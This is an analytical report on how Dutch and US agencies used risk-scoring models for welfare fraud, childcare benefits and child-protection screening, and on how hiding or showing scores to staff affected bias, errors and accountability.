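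Smart Check's safeguards resembled those of the holiday-rental model. The city wrote work instructions to counter automation bias, trained the staff and promised to monitor the model's quality and fairness, although the entry doesn't mention appointing anyone to do this monitoring.

### The first model and its correction

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had investigators re-examine the ones it selected, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

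| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on every measure except the last, where flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The last measure differs because a larger share of the non-Dutch applicants in the data were labelled worth investigating. Dividing 17.68% by 43.88% shows that about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so about 60% were. The same calculation gives 47% for Dutch applicants. A flag is more likely to be right in a group with a higher share of positive cases, even if the model also flags more of the group's innocent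 members. The 60% and 47% figures are based on staff judgements, and the city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It changed the weights of past cases in the training data. Cases of applicants with a Western nationality counted for more if the application had been worth investigating and for less if it had not. The city did the opposite for applicants with a non-Western nationality. In the earlier test, the model had been almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality. After the reweighting, the shares were nearly equal. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy over caseworkers.

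### The pilot

Neither improvement lasted when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in the spring and summer of 2023. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its hit rate was barely different from that of the caseworkers' own screening. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of the original pattern.

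Openresearch.amsterdam, a research platform run by the city, has a more favourable summary of the final evaluation. According to this summary, the model seemed to perform better than the old method, the number of false positives fell, and the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to reconcile with the other results. If the city investigated more people and found problems at about the same rate, the number of people it investigated needlessly must have risen. The summary may mean the proportion of false positives, which could have fallen slightly. Lighthouse Reports' account is better supported because it obtained counts of right and wrong flags by group from the city, although the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results when it reran parts of the analysis.

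"Inconclusive" is a reasonable description of the bias, however. Take invented shares again, and suppose the model wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a 22% difference. The gap is 2.2 percentage points, and its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 800 + 0.122 × 0.878 / 800) = 3.1 points,

so chance alone could explain it. With shares twice as high, the gap would be 4.4 points and the margin 4.1, and chance would be a less likely explanation. The project manager told the journalists that the city could not definitely say that the model did not discriminate. He wanted about another year of testing.

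Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination. The council agreed in April 2024. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to screening by caseworkers, which its own analysis had found more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision", because the old process also had biases.

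### Faults of the model and effects of the display

The surplus of investigations came from the model, not from how staff reacted to a screen. More than half of the cases in its training data were labelled "worth investigating", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low, and a rough calculation shows by how much. If half the training cases are positive, a score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 / 0.44 = 1.27. If only 7% of real applications deserve investigation, those odds shrink by a factor of 0.07 / 0.93, to about 0.10, which is a chance of roughly 9%. A checker shown "0.56" would naturally have taken it to mean that a problem was more likely than not.

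The difference between men and women also arose in the selection, and staff could hardly have noticed it from a list of points, because gender was not among the 15 features. The model's openness helped earlier, in late 2021, when the developers took the Participation Council, a panel of benefit recipients and advocates, through the data and variables. The council objected to the use of year of birth, and the developers removed age from the model. The council still advised the city to stop, arguing that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

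Showing staff the model's output could still have distorted the pilot's figures, because staff decided which flags were wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 applications, of which 40 deserve investigation. Checkers who don't know which applications were flagged approve those 40 for investigation. Checkers who do know might approve another 10, assuming that the model detected something they missed. If the city counts every approval as a hit, the hit rate rises from 40% to 50% even though the model hasn't changed. Staff may also have read unflagged applications less carefully, and the results would not include any errors they missed there.

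The investigators' own habits may also have shaped the results. Before the pilot, caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, and during the pilot the model did the same. In both cases the city's staff judged which flags were wrong. If they cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily, both methods would appear to flag those groups wrongly more often. This can't be the whole explanation, because the original model's errors fell mainly on men and non-Dutch applicants when investigators reviewed its selections. Still, the pilot's figures reflect both the model's selections and the reviewers' judgments.

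The published accounts differ on whether a human reviewed the same applications alongside the model, so it is unclear whether the city could have separated the two. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a human did, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old screening, which left no basis for comparison. The Pulitzer Center article may be referring to the employee who checked the labels. A separate review by caseworkers who did not know the labels would have shown how many of the same applications they would have sent on.

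Even a simple rate of agreement between the first checker and the model would help. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering* (Çapkurt, 2025) describes how the EU's Court of Justice could tell that a German credit score largely determined what bank staff did, because the staff refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. The accounts of Smart Check do not separate the labels that the first checker rejected from the cases that the investigator later cleared, so they don't show how often the first checker disagreed with the model.

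## Dutch childcare benefits and Rotterdam welfare: when staff do not know why a case was selected

Amsterdam's enforcement staff could see what had raised a holiday-rental score, but the officials who checked childcare-benefit applications for the Dutch tax authority could not see what had raised an applicant's score. For at least two and a half years, that score depended partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. This is the main case behind the objection that hiding the reasons for a score conceals discrimination. If the officials had known, one of them might have protested. Rotterdam's welfare model is a harder test of the objection, because caseworkers could not have seen most of its faults in any single file.

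### How the childcare-benefit model selected applications

Childcare benefit reimburses part of what parents pay for registered childcare. The benefits office, Toeslagen, was then a division of the tax authority. It pays the benefit in advance and settles the final amount after the year ends, so a mistake in an application can grow into a large debt. In 2013 the office began using a model to catch such mistakes early. Most of what outsiders know about the model comes from *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

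Toeslagen trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. This produced a scorecard that gave points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. Every month the office ran new applications and changes through the scorecard, and the total points determined a risk score between 0 and 1. Only applications that scored points on several indicators received a high risk score.

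The 100 applications with the highest scores went to officials for a manual check. Toeslagen also described the selection as every application scoring above 0.8, topped up with the highest-scoring applications below that. The two descriptions are consistent if fewer than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

Selection could affect parents before an official had found anything wrong. The office could withhold the new payment until an official approved the application, and it usually asked the parent for evidence.

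The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score. The tax authority told the regulator that these officials did not know why the system had selected a case. They therefore seem to have known only that a case had been flagged, although the regulator does not mention whether they also saw the score.

### Nationality in the score

One indicator in the model recorded whether the applicant was Dutch. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch, and the model did not distinguish among other nationalities. The director of Toeslagen said that not being Dutch raised the risk, but never enough to produce a high score by itself. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens established that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, but the tax authority said it had been in use since 2013.

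The officials did know each applicant's nationality, because it was in the file and they needed it to check eligibility. Parents who are not Dutch qualify for the benefit only if they live in the Netherlands lawfully, and what counts as lawful residence depends partly on their nationality. An official could therefore look up an applicant's nationality for a legitimate reason and see no sign that the model had already used it to score the case.

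The model did not check lawful residence. A German parent registered in Utrecht could have the same right to the benefit as a Dutch neighbour and still get a higher score. The regulator pointed out that Toeslagen could have combined nationality with municipal registration or a valid residence permit. That indicator would have been more informative about entitlement and depended less on nationality. The regulator therefore ruled that the indicator Toeslagen had used was discriminatory.

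The scorecard might have confused officials at first, but they could have seen from it that nationality counted. The May 2018 version gave 8 points to applicants with code 1 and to those whose nationality was missing or unknown, and −1 to those with code 0. The published extract has no key, which officials would have needed to know which way nationality counted. If 1 meant Dutch, the director's account can be right only if more points meant less risk. If 1 meant not Dutch, applicants with missing data got the same points as foreigners.

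Toeslagen removed the indicator because retraining showed that it no longer had predictive value. The tax authority attributed this partly to better public information and an improved application form. By this account, a legal objection played no part. The government later endorsed the regulator's conclusions, according to a letter from the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021). Computable reported that the regulator also imposed a €2.75 million fine for the office's handling of nationality data over the years, which extended well beyond the model.

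### The model's part in the benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was one of the ways parents came under investigation, but Lighthouse Reports considers it unclear how large a role it played. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focuses on the model but does not attribute all the harm to it.

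Much of the harm came from what the tax authority did after selection. It could reclaim everything a family had received because of a missing signature on a childcare contract. If parents labelled as fraudsters had to repay more than €3,000, the authority assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. Parents selected at random would have faced the same rules.

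Parents who asked which document was missing, or which information was wrong, often got no answer. Hidden indicators don't explain this, because an official who has read the file knows that a signature is missing even without knowing why the case was selected.

Toeslagen staff also searched for organised fraud by nationality, without using the model to choose cases. In 2014, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they requested data on all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. In another case they did the same for 363 Bulgarians. The fraud team sometimes looked up risk scores to add to what it knew about a case.

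These searches complicate the objection to hiding the reasons for a selection from staff. The staff knew that nationality was the criterion, because they had typed it into the request, and they went ahead. Showing officials the reasons for a selection helps only if they recognise a bad reason and have somewhere to report it.

### Rotterdam's ranking

Rotterdam has about 30,000 welfare recipients and re-examines some of them each year to check that they are still entitled to benefits. From 2017 to 2021, the city chose them with the help of a model it had first developed with the consultancy Accenture. The model's 315 inputs included age, sex, neighbourhood, the length of a person's last relationship and how often they had emailed the city.

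The 2020 and 2021 version of Rotterdam's model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each new tree corrected the errors of the earlier ones, unlike in Amsterdam's holiday-rental model, which averaged trees built separately. The software combined the trees' results into a score between 0 and 1. The city ranked all recipients by score and referred those at the top for investigation. Lighthouse Reports describes this group both as the top 10%, which would be about 3,000 people, and as an average of 1,000 people a year. Presumably the city did not have time to investigate everyone in the top 10%.

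The journalists obtained the model, its code and, through an error by the city, the training data on 12,707 people. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as female in one and male in the other, and left the other inputs unchanged. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the high-risk threshold. They did the same for other traits, and also compared groups in the original data.

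| Comparison | How much more often the model flagged the first group | Other inputs held equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 1.25 times | Yes |
| Poor and strong command of Dutch | 2.22 times | Yes |
| People with and without financial problems | More than 2 times | No |
| Parents and non-parents | A little over 2 times | No |
| Profile of a migrant mother and profile of a single Dutch man | More than 5 times | Yes, apart from the traits in the profiles |

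Parenthood itself explains little of the gap between parents and others. When the journalists set everyone's number of children to one, the model flagged about 10.9% of people instead of the 10% that the threshold was set to flag. Most of the gap came from things that tend to go with having children, such as a past relationship.

WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), written with Lighthouse Reports, shows how traits add up for one person. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam was number 16,815 on a list where a higher number meant more risk and the top 10% began at 27,000. Changing his sex moved him up 4,542 places. Two children added 2,134 places, a recent break-up after a long relationship 3,267 and trouble paying bills 1,959. He ended up at

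16,815 + 4,542 + 2,134 + 3,267 + 1,959 = 28,717,

which is inside the top group, although no single change would have put him there.

These figures show only whom the model flagged more often. The journalists could not compare error rates because the city refused to release data on which of the people it had investigated had broken the rules. There is still good reason to doubt the scores for young people. Age was by far the most important input and could by itself move the average score from 0.45 to 0.559. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have had about 880.

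### What Rotterdam's investigators knew

The documents do not make clear whether the officials who re-examined cases, called income consultants, knew why a person had been selected. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a set of answers to the city council, the executive wrote that it made no difference to a re-examination whether the model or a random draw had selected the person, and that the income consultants always followed the same procedure. They could have done so and still known which people the model had selected.

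Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment, states more explicitly that the official who carries out a re-examination does not know how the person was selected. But the city wrote this in January 2023 about a planned successor to the model, when it was selecting everyone at random. Investigators probably did not see scores or reasons between 2017 and 2021, since neither document mentions it, but the city has not documented a blind procedure for those years.

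The circumstances in Rotterdam would have suited a blind comparison of model-selected and random cases. Until 2021 the city selected people with the model, at random and through thematic studies, for example of all men in one postcode area. An income consultant would soon have recognised a thematic study, but might not have been able to tell the model's selections from the random ones.

Like the officials, the welfare recipients did not know why the algorithm had selected them. Members of parliament cited a finding by Rotterdam's Court of Audit that recipients could not possibly know this. In the reply, Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), the state secretary for the interior did not dispute the finding and wrote that Rotterdam knew it had to communicate more clearly.

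Staff not knowing why a case was selected mattered more to some recipients than to others. Rotterdam describes a re-examination as a periodic conversation and says that its fraud investigations start from a concrete tip and never involve an algorithm. Lighthouse Reports found that some of the model's referrals ended with a check of bank statements and others with home visits in which investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes. Both accounts could be true if something said in the conversation led to the home visit.

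### What a caseworker could have noticed

Staff who can't see why a case was selected can't notice when the reason is unlawful or absurd, and they can't explain the selection to the person under review. Amnesty International argues that the childcare-benefit model was a black box that obstructed accountability and left parents unable to defend themselves. It wants the Dutch government to stop using black-box systems in high-risk areas like social security fraud.

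The nationality indicator fits this objection well. The fault was using the indicator at all, so seeing "not Dutch" with points next to it in a single file would have been enough to make an official ask whether the law allowed it.

Rotterdam's model had faults of this kind too. Caseworkers' own assessments supplied 54 of the 315 inputs. The model coded the general comments field as 1 if it contained anything and 0 if it was empty, so a remark that someone was eager to achieve results had the same effect as a remark that they were not. A caseworker who had written a compliment and later saw "comment present" among the reasons for an investigation would have spotted the mistake. But according to WIRED, the caseworkers' manual did not mention that the model used their notes.

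But a caseworker who sees one file at a time will rarely detect a statistical pattern. If half of Rotterdam's recipients are women and the model flags women 1.25 times as often as men, women make up 1.25 / 2.25 = 56% of the people it flags. A caseworker with 100 of those files would see about 56 women on average instead of 50, but chance alone can move the count by ten in either direction. They would need more than 300 files before a gap of this size stood out, and they would also have to know the share of women among all recipients. An auditor with a year's 1,000 selections could see the gap clearly.

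The language gap was larger. Suppose a third of recipients have a poor command of Dutch. At a ratio of 2.22, they would account for 53 of the caseworker's 100 files instead of 33, and an attentive caseworker might well notice. Per-feature scores would have helped less than one might expect, because the model measured language through about 20 inputs. If each input raised the score by 0.005 (an invented figure), language would add 0.1 in total, nearly as much as age could, but it might not appear on a screen that listed only the five largest reasons.

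Whether showing reasons would have helped therefore depends on the fault.

| Fault | Could a caseworker see it in one file with per-feature scores? | What an auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator for not being Dutch | Yes | The list of indicators |
| Praise and criticism counted alike | Yes, if they know what the comment said | Definitions of the inputs |
| Language measured through some 20 inputs | Hardly | The list of inputs, the model and test data |
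| Women flagged more often than comparable men | No | The model and test data |
| Too few young people in the training data | No | The training data and population figures |
| Wrong flags more common in one group | No | Results of investigations by group |

Nobody needs to see why a particular case was selected to catch the first two faults. Toeslagen could have given its officials the list of indicators and still hidden how each application had scored. An official who read "Dutch or not Dutch" on that list could have objected without learning the score of the application under review. Staff who know the list can guess more easily which files the model picked, which weakens blind review, but that drawback seems small compared with the benefit of exposing an unlawful indicator.

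Audits can also miss problems, even ones visible in the list of inputs. Before the Court of Audit began its work, Rotterdam had its own auditors examine the model. The city's summary, which the state secretary passed on to parliament, said that the city had thought carefully about preventing bias and that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. But sex was one of the inputs, and Dutch equal-treatment law prohibits discrimination on that ground. The Court of Audit was more critical and warned of biased outcomes in *gekleurde technologie* (Rekenkamer Rotterdam, 2021). The city accepted all its recommendations.

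Rotterdam had the means to find the patterns itself. The model's code included a test for whether certain groups, including women and young people, appeared too often among the highest scores. The city never ran that test, though it ran similar ones and found groups that were overrepresented. It changed the model's set of inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021.

### What separates blind review from opacity

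Officials in both systems may have known equally little about why a case was selected, and a UWV employee with an unmarked file may know just as little. An agency that deliberately hides the reasons to protect officials' judgement has to compensate with other measures, and Toeslagen had almost none of these.

One option is to add randomly chosen cases to those the model selects, as UWV does. The regulator's description of the childcare-benefit model doesn't mention this. Without it, an official at Toeslagen who found an application in order could not explain its selection as random. Rotterdam drew some cases at random, so its officials at least had that possible explanation.

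Random cases also give an agency better data for its next model. Half the people in Rotterdam's training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample, partly because the city had selected many of them through tips and thematic studies. For the planned successor, Rotterdam decided to use only results from people it had selected at random, so that biases from the other selection methods would not carry over.

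Blind review also depends on auditors who can obtain the model itself and need not trust the agency's description of it. In July 2017 the tax authority assured the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks on childcare-benefit applicants. In April 2019 the director of Toeslagen admitted that this answer had been incomplete. By then the regulator was visiting the offices, taking statements and demanding documents, including eight scorecards. It published its findings more than three years after the first tip. Its chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said at the presentation that the tax authority had misled the regulator several times, according to Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*. The regulator might never have found the nationality indicator if it had only had the 2017 answer.

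Auditors can only examine what the agency has kept. Toeslagen had not documented how it trained the model before March 2016, so the regulator could not verify the tax authority's statement that the indicator went back to 2013. Rotterdam kept more, but could not explain why the language field was coded 0 for about half the people in its data.

Records matter even more when the official doesn't know why a person was selected, because nobody can ask the official later. When the model selects a case, the agency has to store the score, the contribution of each feature and the version of the model. Toeslagen updated its scorecard regularly, and by May 2019 the nationality indicator was no longer on it. If a parent selected in May 2018 had asked for the reason a year later, staff relying on the updated scorecard would have given the wrong answer.

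In Rotterdam's plans for a successor model, the official would not know how someone had been selected, but the model would be simple enough for the city to explain that person's score to them. The city paused the project in 2023, before using the new model, so this combination remains untested there.

The remaining safeguard is a presumption of innocence, which means the agency treats a file as in order until an official finds something wrong with it. Rotterdam itself estimated that its model was only 50% better than random selection. If that refers to the hit rate, and 21% of recipients have broken a rule, about 32% of the people selected had broken one, some of them by honest mistake. The other two-thirds had nothing wrong with their benefit.

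At Toeslagen, a high score could stop a payment before an official had looked at the application. Suppose the model selected a family because the register still listed the address of their old childcare centre, 80 kilometres away. The parents could send in every contract and payslip they had, but neither they nor the official withholding their money would know that the address was the problem. An agency that hides the reason from both of them should at least keep paying until the official has found an error.

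## Child-protection screeners who see a score

In child protection, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, shows a model's score to one official and hides it from the next. A hotline call screener sees the score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool before staff decide whether to investigate a report about a family. If they decide to investigate, a different caseworker does so and never sees the score.

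### From a phone call to a score

The hotline received 15,768 reports in 2017, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse. The other 11,751 reports chiefly alleged neglect, and staff could either investigate or close most of them. The screener questions the caller, looks up the family in the county's linked records and runs the tool. These steps typically take 30 to 60 minutes in total. A supervisor makes the final decision.

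The first version of the tool, introduced in August 2016, used more than 100 pieces of data, such as earlier reports, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health treatment. For each child, it estimated the chance of placement in foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the chance of another report within two years if it did not. Each estimate became a score from 1 to 20, with each step covering a twentieth of the cases. The screener saw only the highest score among all the children on the report. The county dropped the prediction of another report in November 2018 because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

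The screener does not always see a number. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes three displays:

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, all children 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Close the report |
| All other combinations | The number | None |

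At the extremes, then, the screener gets only a flag. Closing a high-risk report takes a supervisor's explicit approval.

Supervisors often allow staff not to investigate a report that the tool has automatically flagged. According to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), staff investigated 61% of these reports between December 2016 and November 2018. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports 79% for a slightly different period. It counts children instead of reports, which may explain part of the difference.

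### What the investigator knows

According to the county's documents, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The department says the score should not affect the assessment of maltreatment or the decision to open a case or remove a child. The Associated Press (2017) reported the same policy in the tool's first year and said it was meant to avoid biasing investigators who visit the home. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, add that screeners work in a central office and investigators in regional ones, so the score is unlikely to spread by word of mouth.

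Investigators know that a screener and a supervisor thought the report worth investigating, so this review is not fully blind. They may also guess that the score was high, since a high score probably contributed to the decision if the allegation is weak and the family has a long history with the county.

Hiding the score also makes tests of the model more reliable. The tool predicts removal from the home. If an investigator saw a score of 19 and pressed harder for removal because of it, the score would help cause the outcome it predicted, and the next version of the model would be trained on that outcome. The department has defended removal as a reasonably independent outcome because a judge decides and every party has a lawyer. That defence would be weaker if the caseworker who gathers the evidence had seen the score.

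The county can also check the tool's scores against abuse allegations, which serve a purpose somewhat like UWV's random additions. The tool scores these allegations, but the county investigates all of them, so it can compare scores with findings across the whole range of scores. The comparison is less informative about neglect, which makes up most of what the screeners have to judge.

### A fault that displayed wrong scores

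For at least the first sixteen months, the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. Some database queries about a family returned zero when the true value was higher, so a parent with several earlier reports might count as having none. Screeners did not know about the fault.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what screeners do when the score they see is wrong. They recalculated the scores with the correct data and compared them with the scores shown on screen. The data covered 11,802 reports on which staff had discretion, from January 2015, before the tool was introduced, to December 2017.

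Most displayed scores were right or nearly right. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined a later, partly overlapping set of reports and found that, among experienced screeners, displayed scores averaged 13.5 and recalculated scores averaged 14.6. In a few cases, the displayed score for foster care was more than 12 points too low.

At that time, a foster-care score of 18 or more put a "mandatory" label on the report, although a supervisor could still close it. The main results were:

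| Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score 11 to 15, all others | About 30% |

Staff therefore followed wrong labels less often than correct ones. The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the rate for correct labels must be higher. If, hypothetically, a fifth of the labels were wrong, that rate would be (66 − 0.2 × 57) / 0.8, or about 68%. But staff still investigated 57% of the families that the tool had labelled by mistake.

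The screeners did much better with scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for services in more than half of the investigations where that score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Because the investigators had seen neither the displayed score nor the correct one, their findings are independent evidence that the screeners were right not to rely on the displayed score.

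### How screeners could resist

Screeners could check almost everything the tool got wrong against another source. The fault affected the figures used to calculate the score but not the records themselves, so screeners could still find the earlier reports there. They also heard the call, which the model did not use, and a teacher's description of a bruise or a neighbour's account of a child alone at night could outweigh the score. Many had done the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read a family's records without it.

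De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether showing reasons next to the score would have helped. A screener who saw "earlier reports: 0" for a family with six might have discovered the fault. Automation bias might instead have led the screener to trust the summary and never open the records, which would have removed the check that worked.

Seeing the scores did make staff suspicious of them. In a survey for the department's *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2019), 72% of call screeners said that a score occasionally seemed inaccurate. They could not have noticed this if the scores had been hidden. Their suspicion did not lead to a quick fix, however. Cheng and Chouldechova date the fix to February 2019, two and a half years after the launch, although Cheng and colleagues treat the scores from 2018 onwards as correct.

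A score shown without an explanation is hard to report as wrong. According to the department, screeners interviewed later did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different data to work out what changed the score.

### What the fault cannot show about anchoring

Screeners who resisted wrong scores may still have been influenced by them. Nobody recorded what the same staff would have decided on the same reports without seeing a score.

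Suppose two groups of families both have a displayed score of 13. The first has a long history that the fault left out of the calculation, and the second has a short one. Without any score, staff would investigate 70% of the first group and 25% of the second. Suppose also that a 13 suggests a rate of 40%, and that seeing it moves each group's rate a third of the way towards 40%. Staff would then investigate 60% and 30%, close to what the study found for scores of 11 to 15. They would appear not to have been misled by the error, although seeing the score had stopped them from investigating 10% of the families in the first group.

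Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was far too low. This is harder to reconcile with strong anchoring, which should have lowered that share. But the errors were not random, because the fault erased history. The families with the largest errors may have had the longest records, which gave staff more reason to investigate.

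The tool clearly affected screening decisions, as staff investigated 71% of such cases after its introduction, up from 58% before. If the displayed score made no difference within this group, it cannot explain the whole rise. Perhaps the tool led screeners to take family history more seriously in general.

The order of the steps also matters, and accounts of it differ. Cheng and colleagues describe screeners who wrote their recommendation before running the tool, while Cheng and Chouldechova describe screeners who weigh the score before making a recommendation. Either way, the screener has heard the caller before seeing the score. The supervisor receives the report and the score together, so the score is more likely to anchor the supervisor, who makes the final decision. The study did not separate the screener's judgements from the supervisor's.

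### Experienced and newer screeners

If experience helped staff resist wrong scores, that protection would weaken as experienced staff left. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked both before and after the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners, who had only done the job with the tool, and 49 temporary workers. Their main analysis covered 28,736 reports from December 2016 to December 2019.

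Junior screeners' decisions tracked the score more closely than senior screeners' did. Among otherwise similar reports, each extra point of score was associated with a rise of 1.1 percentage points in a junior's chance of investigating and 0.8 percentage points in a senior's. Between scores of 1 and 20, that adds up to about 21 percentage points for juniors and 15 for seniors. The temporary workers resembled the seniors, which is hard to explain by experience alone. Seniors also investigated more often at every score, perhaps because supervisors sometimes gave them the more complex reports.

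Yet the juniors handled the faulty scores as well as the seniors did. When the displayed score was too low, all three groups investigated more often than the score indicated, and by similar amounts, but none of them corrected much for scores that were too high. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that staff would rather investigate a family needlessly than leave a child in danger. A score that is too high is also harder to refute, because a screener can find a missing report in the records but can hardly find proof that a family is safe.

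### Racial gaps with and without discretion

The county left race out of the model, but other data, such as criminal records, correlate with it. Cheng and colleagues compared the decisions staff had made with those that would have resulted from using the tool alone. They assumed that every child with a score of 15 or more would then have been investigated.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap in percentage points |
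|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Staff with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |
| The tool alone (hypothetical) | 71% | 51% | 20 |

Staff more than halved the gap that the tool alone would have produced. The size of the effect depends on the cut-off, and 15 gives nearly the largest gap of those the researchers tried, but staff had a smaller gap than the tool at every cut-off from 10 to 20. In interviews, screeners and supervisors said they looked at the whole report and adjusted for what the tool missed.

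The county never let the tool decide alone, so the difference between the first two rows matters more for policy. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied that difference with data from 2010 to 2019. They estimate that the tool reduced the gap in investigations from 10.9 percentage points by 3.3 points. Among reports with the highest scores, it reduced the gap by 6 points, or 65%. They attribute much of that reduction to the default that sends those reports to investigation. The overall gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly returned, but the reduction for the highest scores lasted.

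Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county. Their estimates have also fallen. The department's summary, which relies on a 2023 draft, reports an 83% reduction for the highest scores.

The gap in removals within three months also narrowed, by an estimated 1.7 points, although that figure is less certain. Investigators did not see the score, so the change presumably came from which families they were sent to. A smaller gap could mean that the county missed more children in danger, but the share of reports that were both closed by staff and followed by a removal within six months fell for both groups, from 1.5% to 1.2% for white children and from 3.0% to 2.7% for Black children.

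Cheng and Chouldechova found no direct link between race and the decision once they accounted for the allegations, the children's ages and similar facts. This is consistent with the other studies, because it means that the raw racial gap arose through differences in those facts. The differences may themselves reflect unequal treatment, for example if neighbours or teachers report some families more readily than others.

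### What caseworkers say when they open the score

Statistics on decisions don't show what staff were thinking. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from verbatim transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers decided which of 207 reports to investigate. Only some teams could see a score, because the county had assigned access at random for a larger trial.

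The tool resembled Allegheny's. It used 460 pieces of data to produce a score from 1 to 20 for the risk of removal within two years. Teams went through the family's history and the new report and reached a view together before opening the score. They spent about 12 minutes of a meeting on each report.

When a score matched the team's view, the discussion ended. One caseworker said that a low score "makes sense", and the researchers never saw anyone question a score that matched their own view. A wrong score would therefore have gone unnoticed whenever it supported the team's decision.

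Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless. The teams had to choose between two options, and a middling score didn't help them decide. The screen also displayed the predicted chance of removal for each score, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. The percentages would have given them some reason to ignore middling scores, because the predicted risk changed little in that range. They would also have shown the teams that even a 20 meant only a 35% chance of removal. Allegheny's display therefore seems odd, because it shows middling scores as numbers but replaces many of the extreme ones with a notice.

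Extreme scores got caseworkers' attention but seldom changed their decisions. When a score contradicted their judgment, they looked for flaws in it. Some said it gave too much weight to the past and could not reflect a recent divorce or relapse. Others suspected it was too sensitive to particular facts, such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context they had, such as a counsellor already helping the family. One team closed a report with a score of 19, arguing that the family's problems were old and that the agency had already looked into them.

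Many of these objections were reasonable, since the model did not use the new report. Others rested on misunderstandings. One caseworker thought a score was probably low because the only history was a drunk-driving charge, but the model did not use parents' criminal records. Staff had received three hours of training and knew little about how the tool worked.

Only two decisions changed, both towards more intervention. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family.

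The researchers also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, but with so few reports, this is weak evidence. Their estimate for the change in the log-odds of an investigation is −0.02 per point, with a standard error of 0.04, so the upper end of the 95% interval is about 0.06. At that upper end, the odds of an investigation would triple between a score of 1 and a score of 20. The caseworkers also knew that a camera was recording them, and the tool was new.

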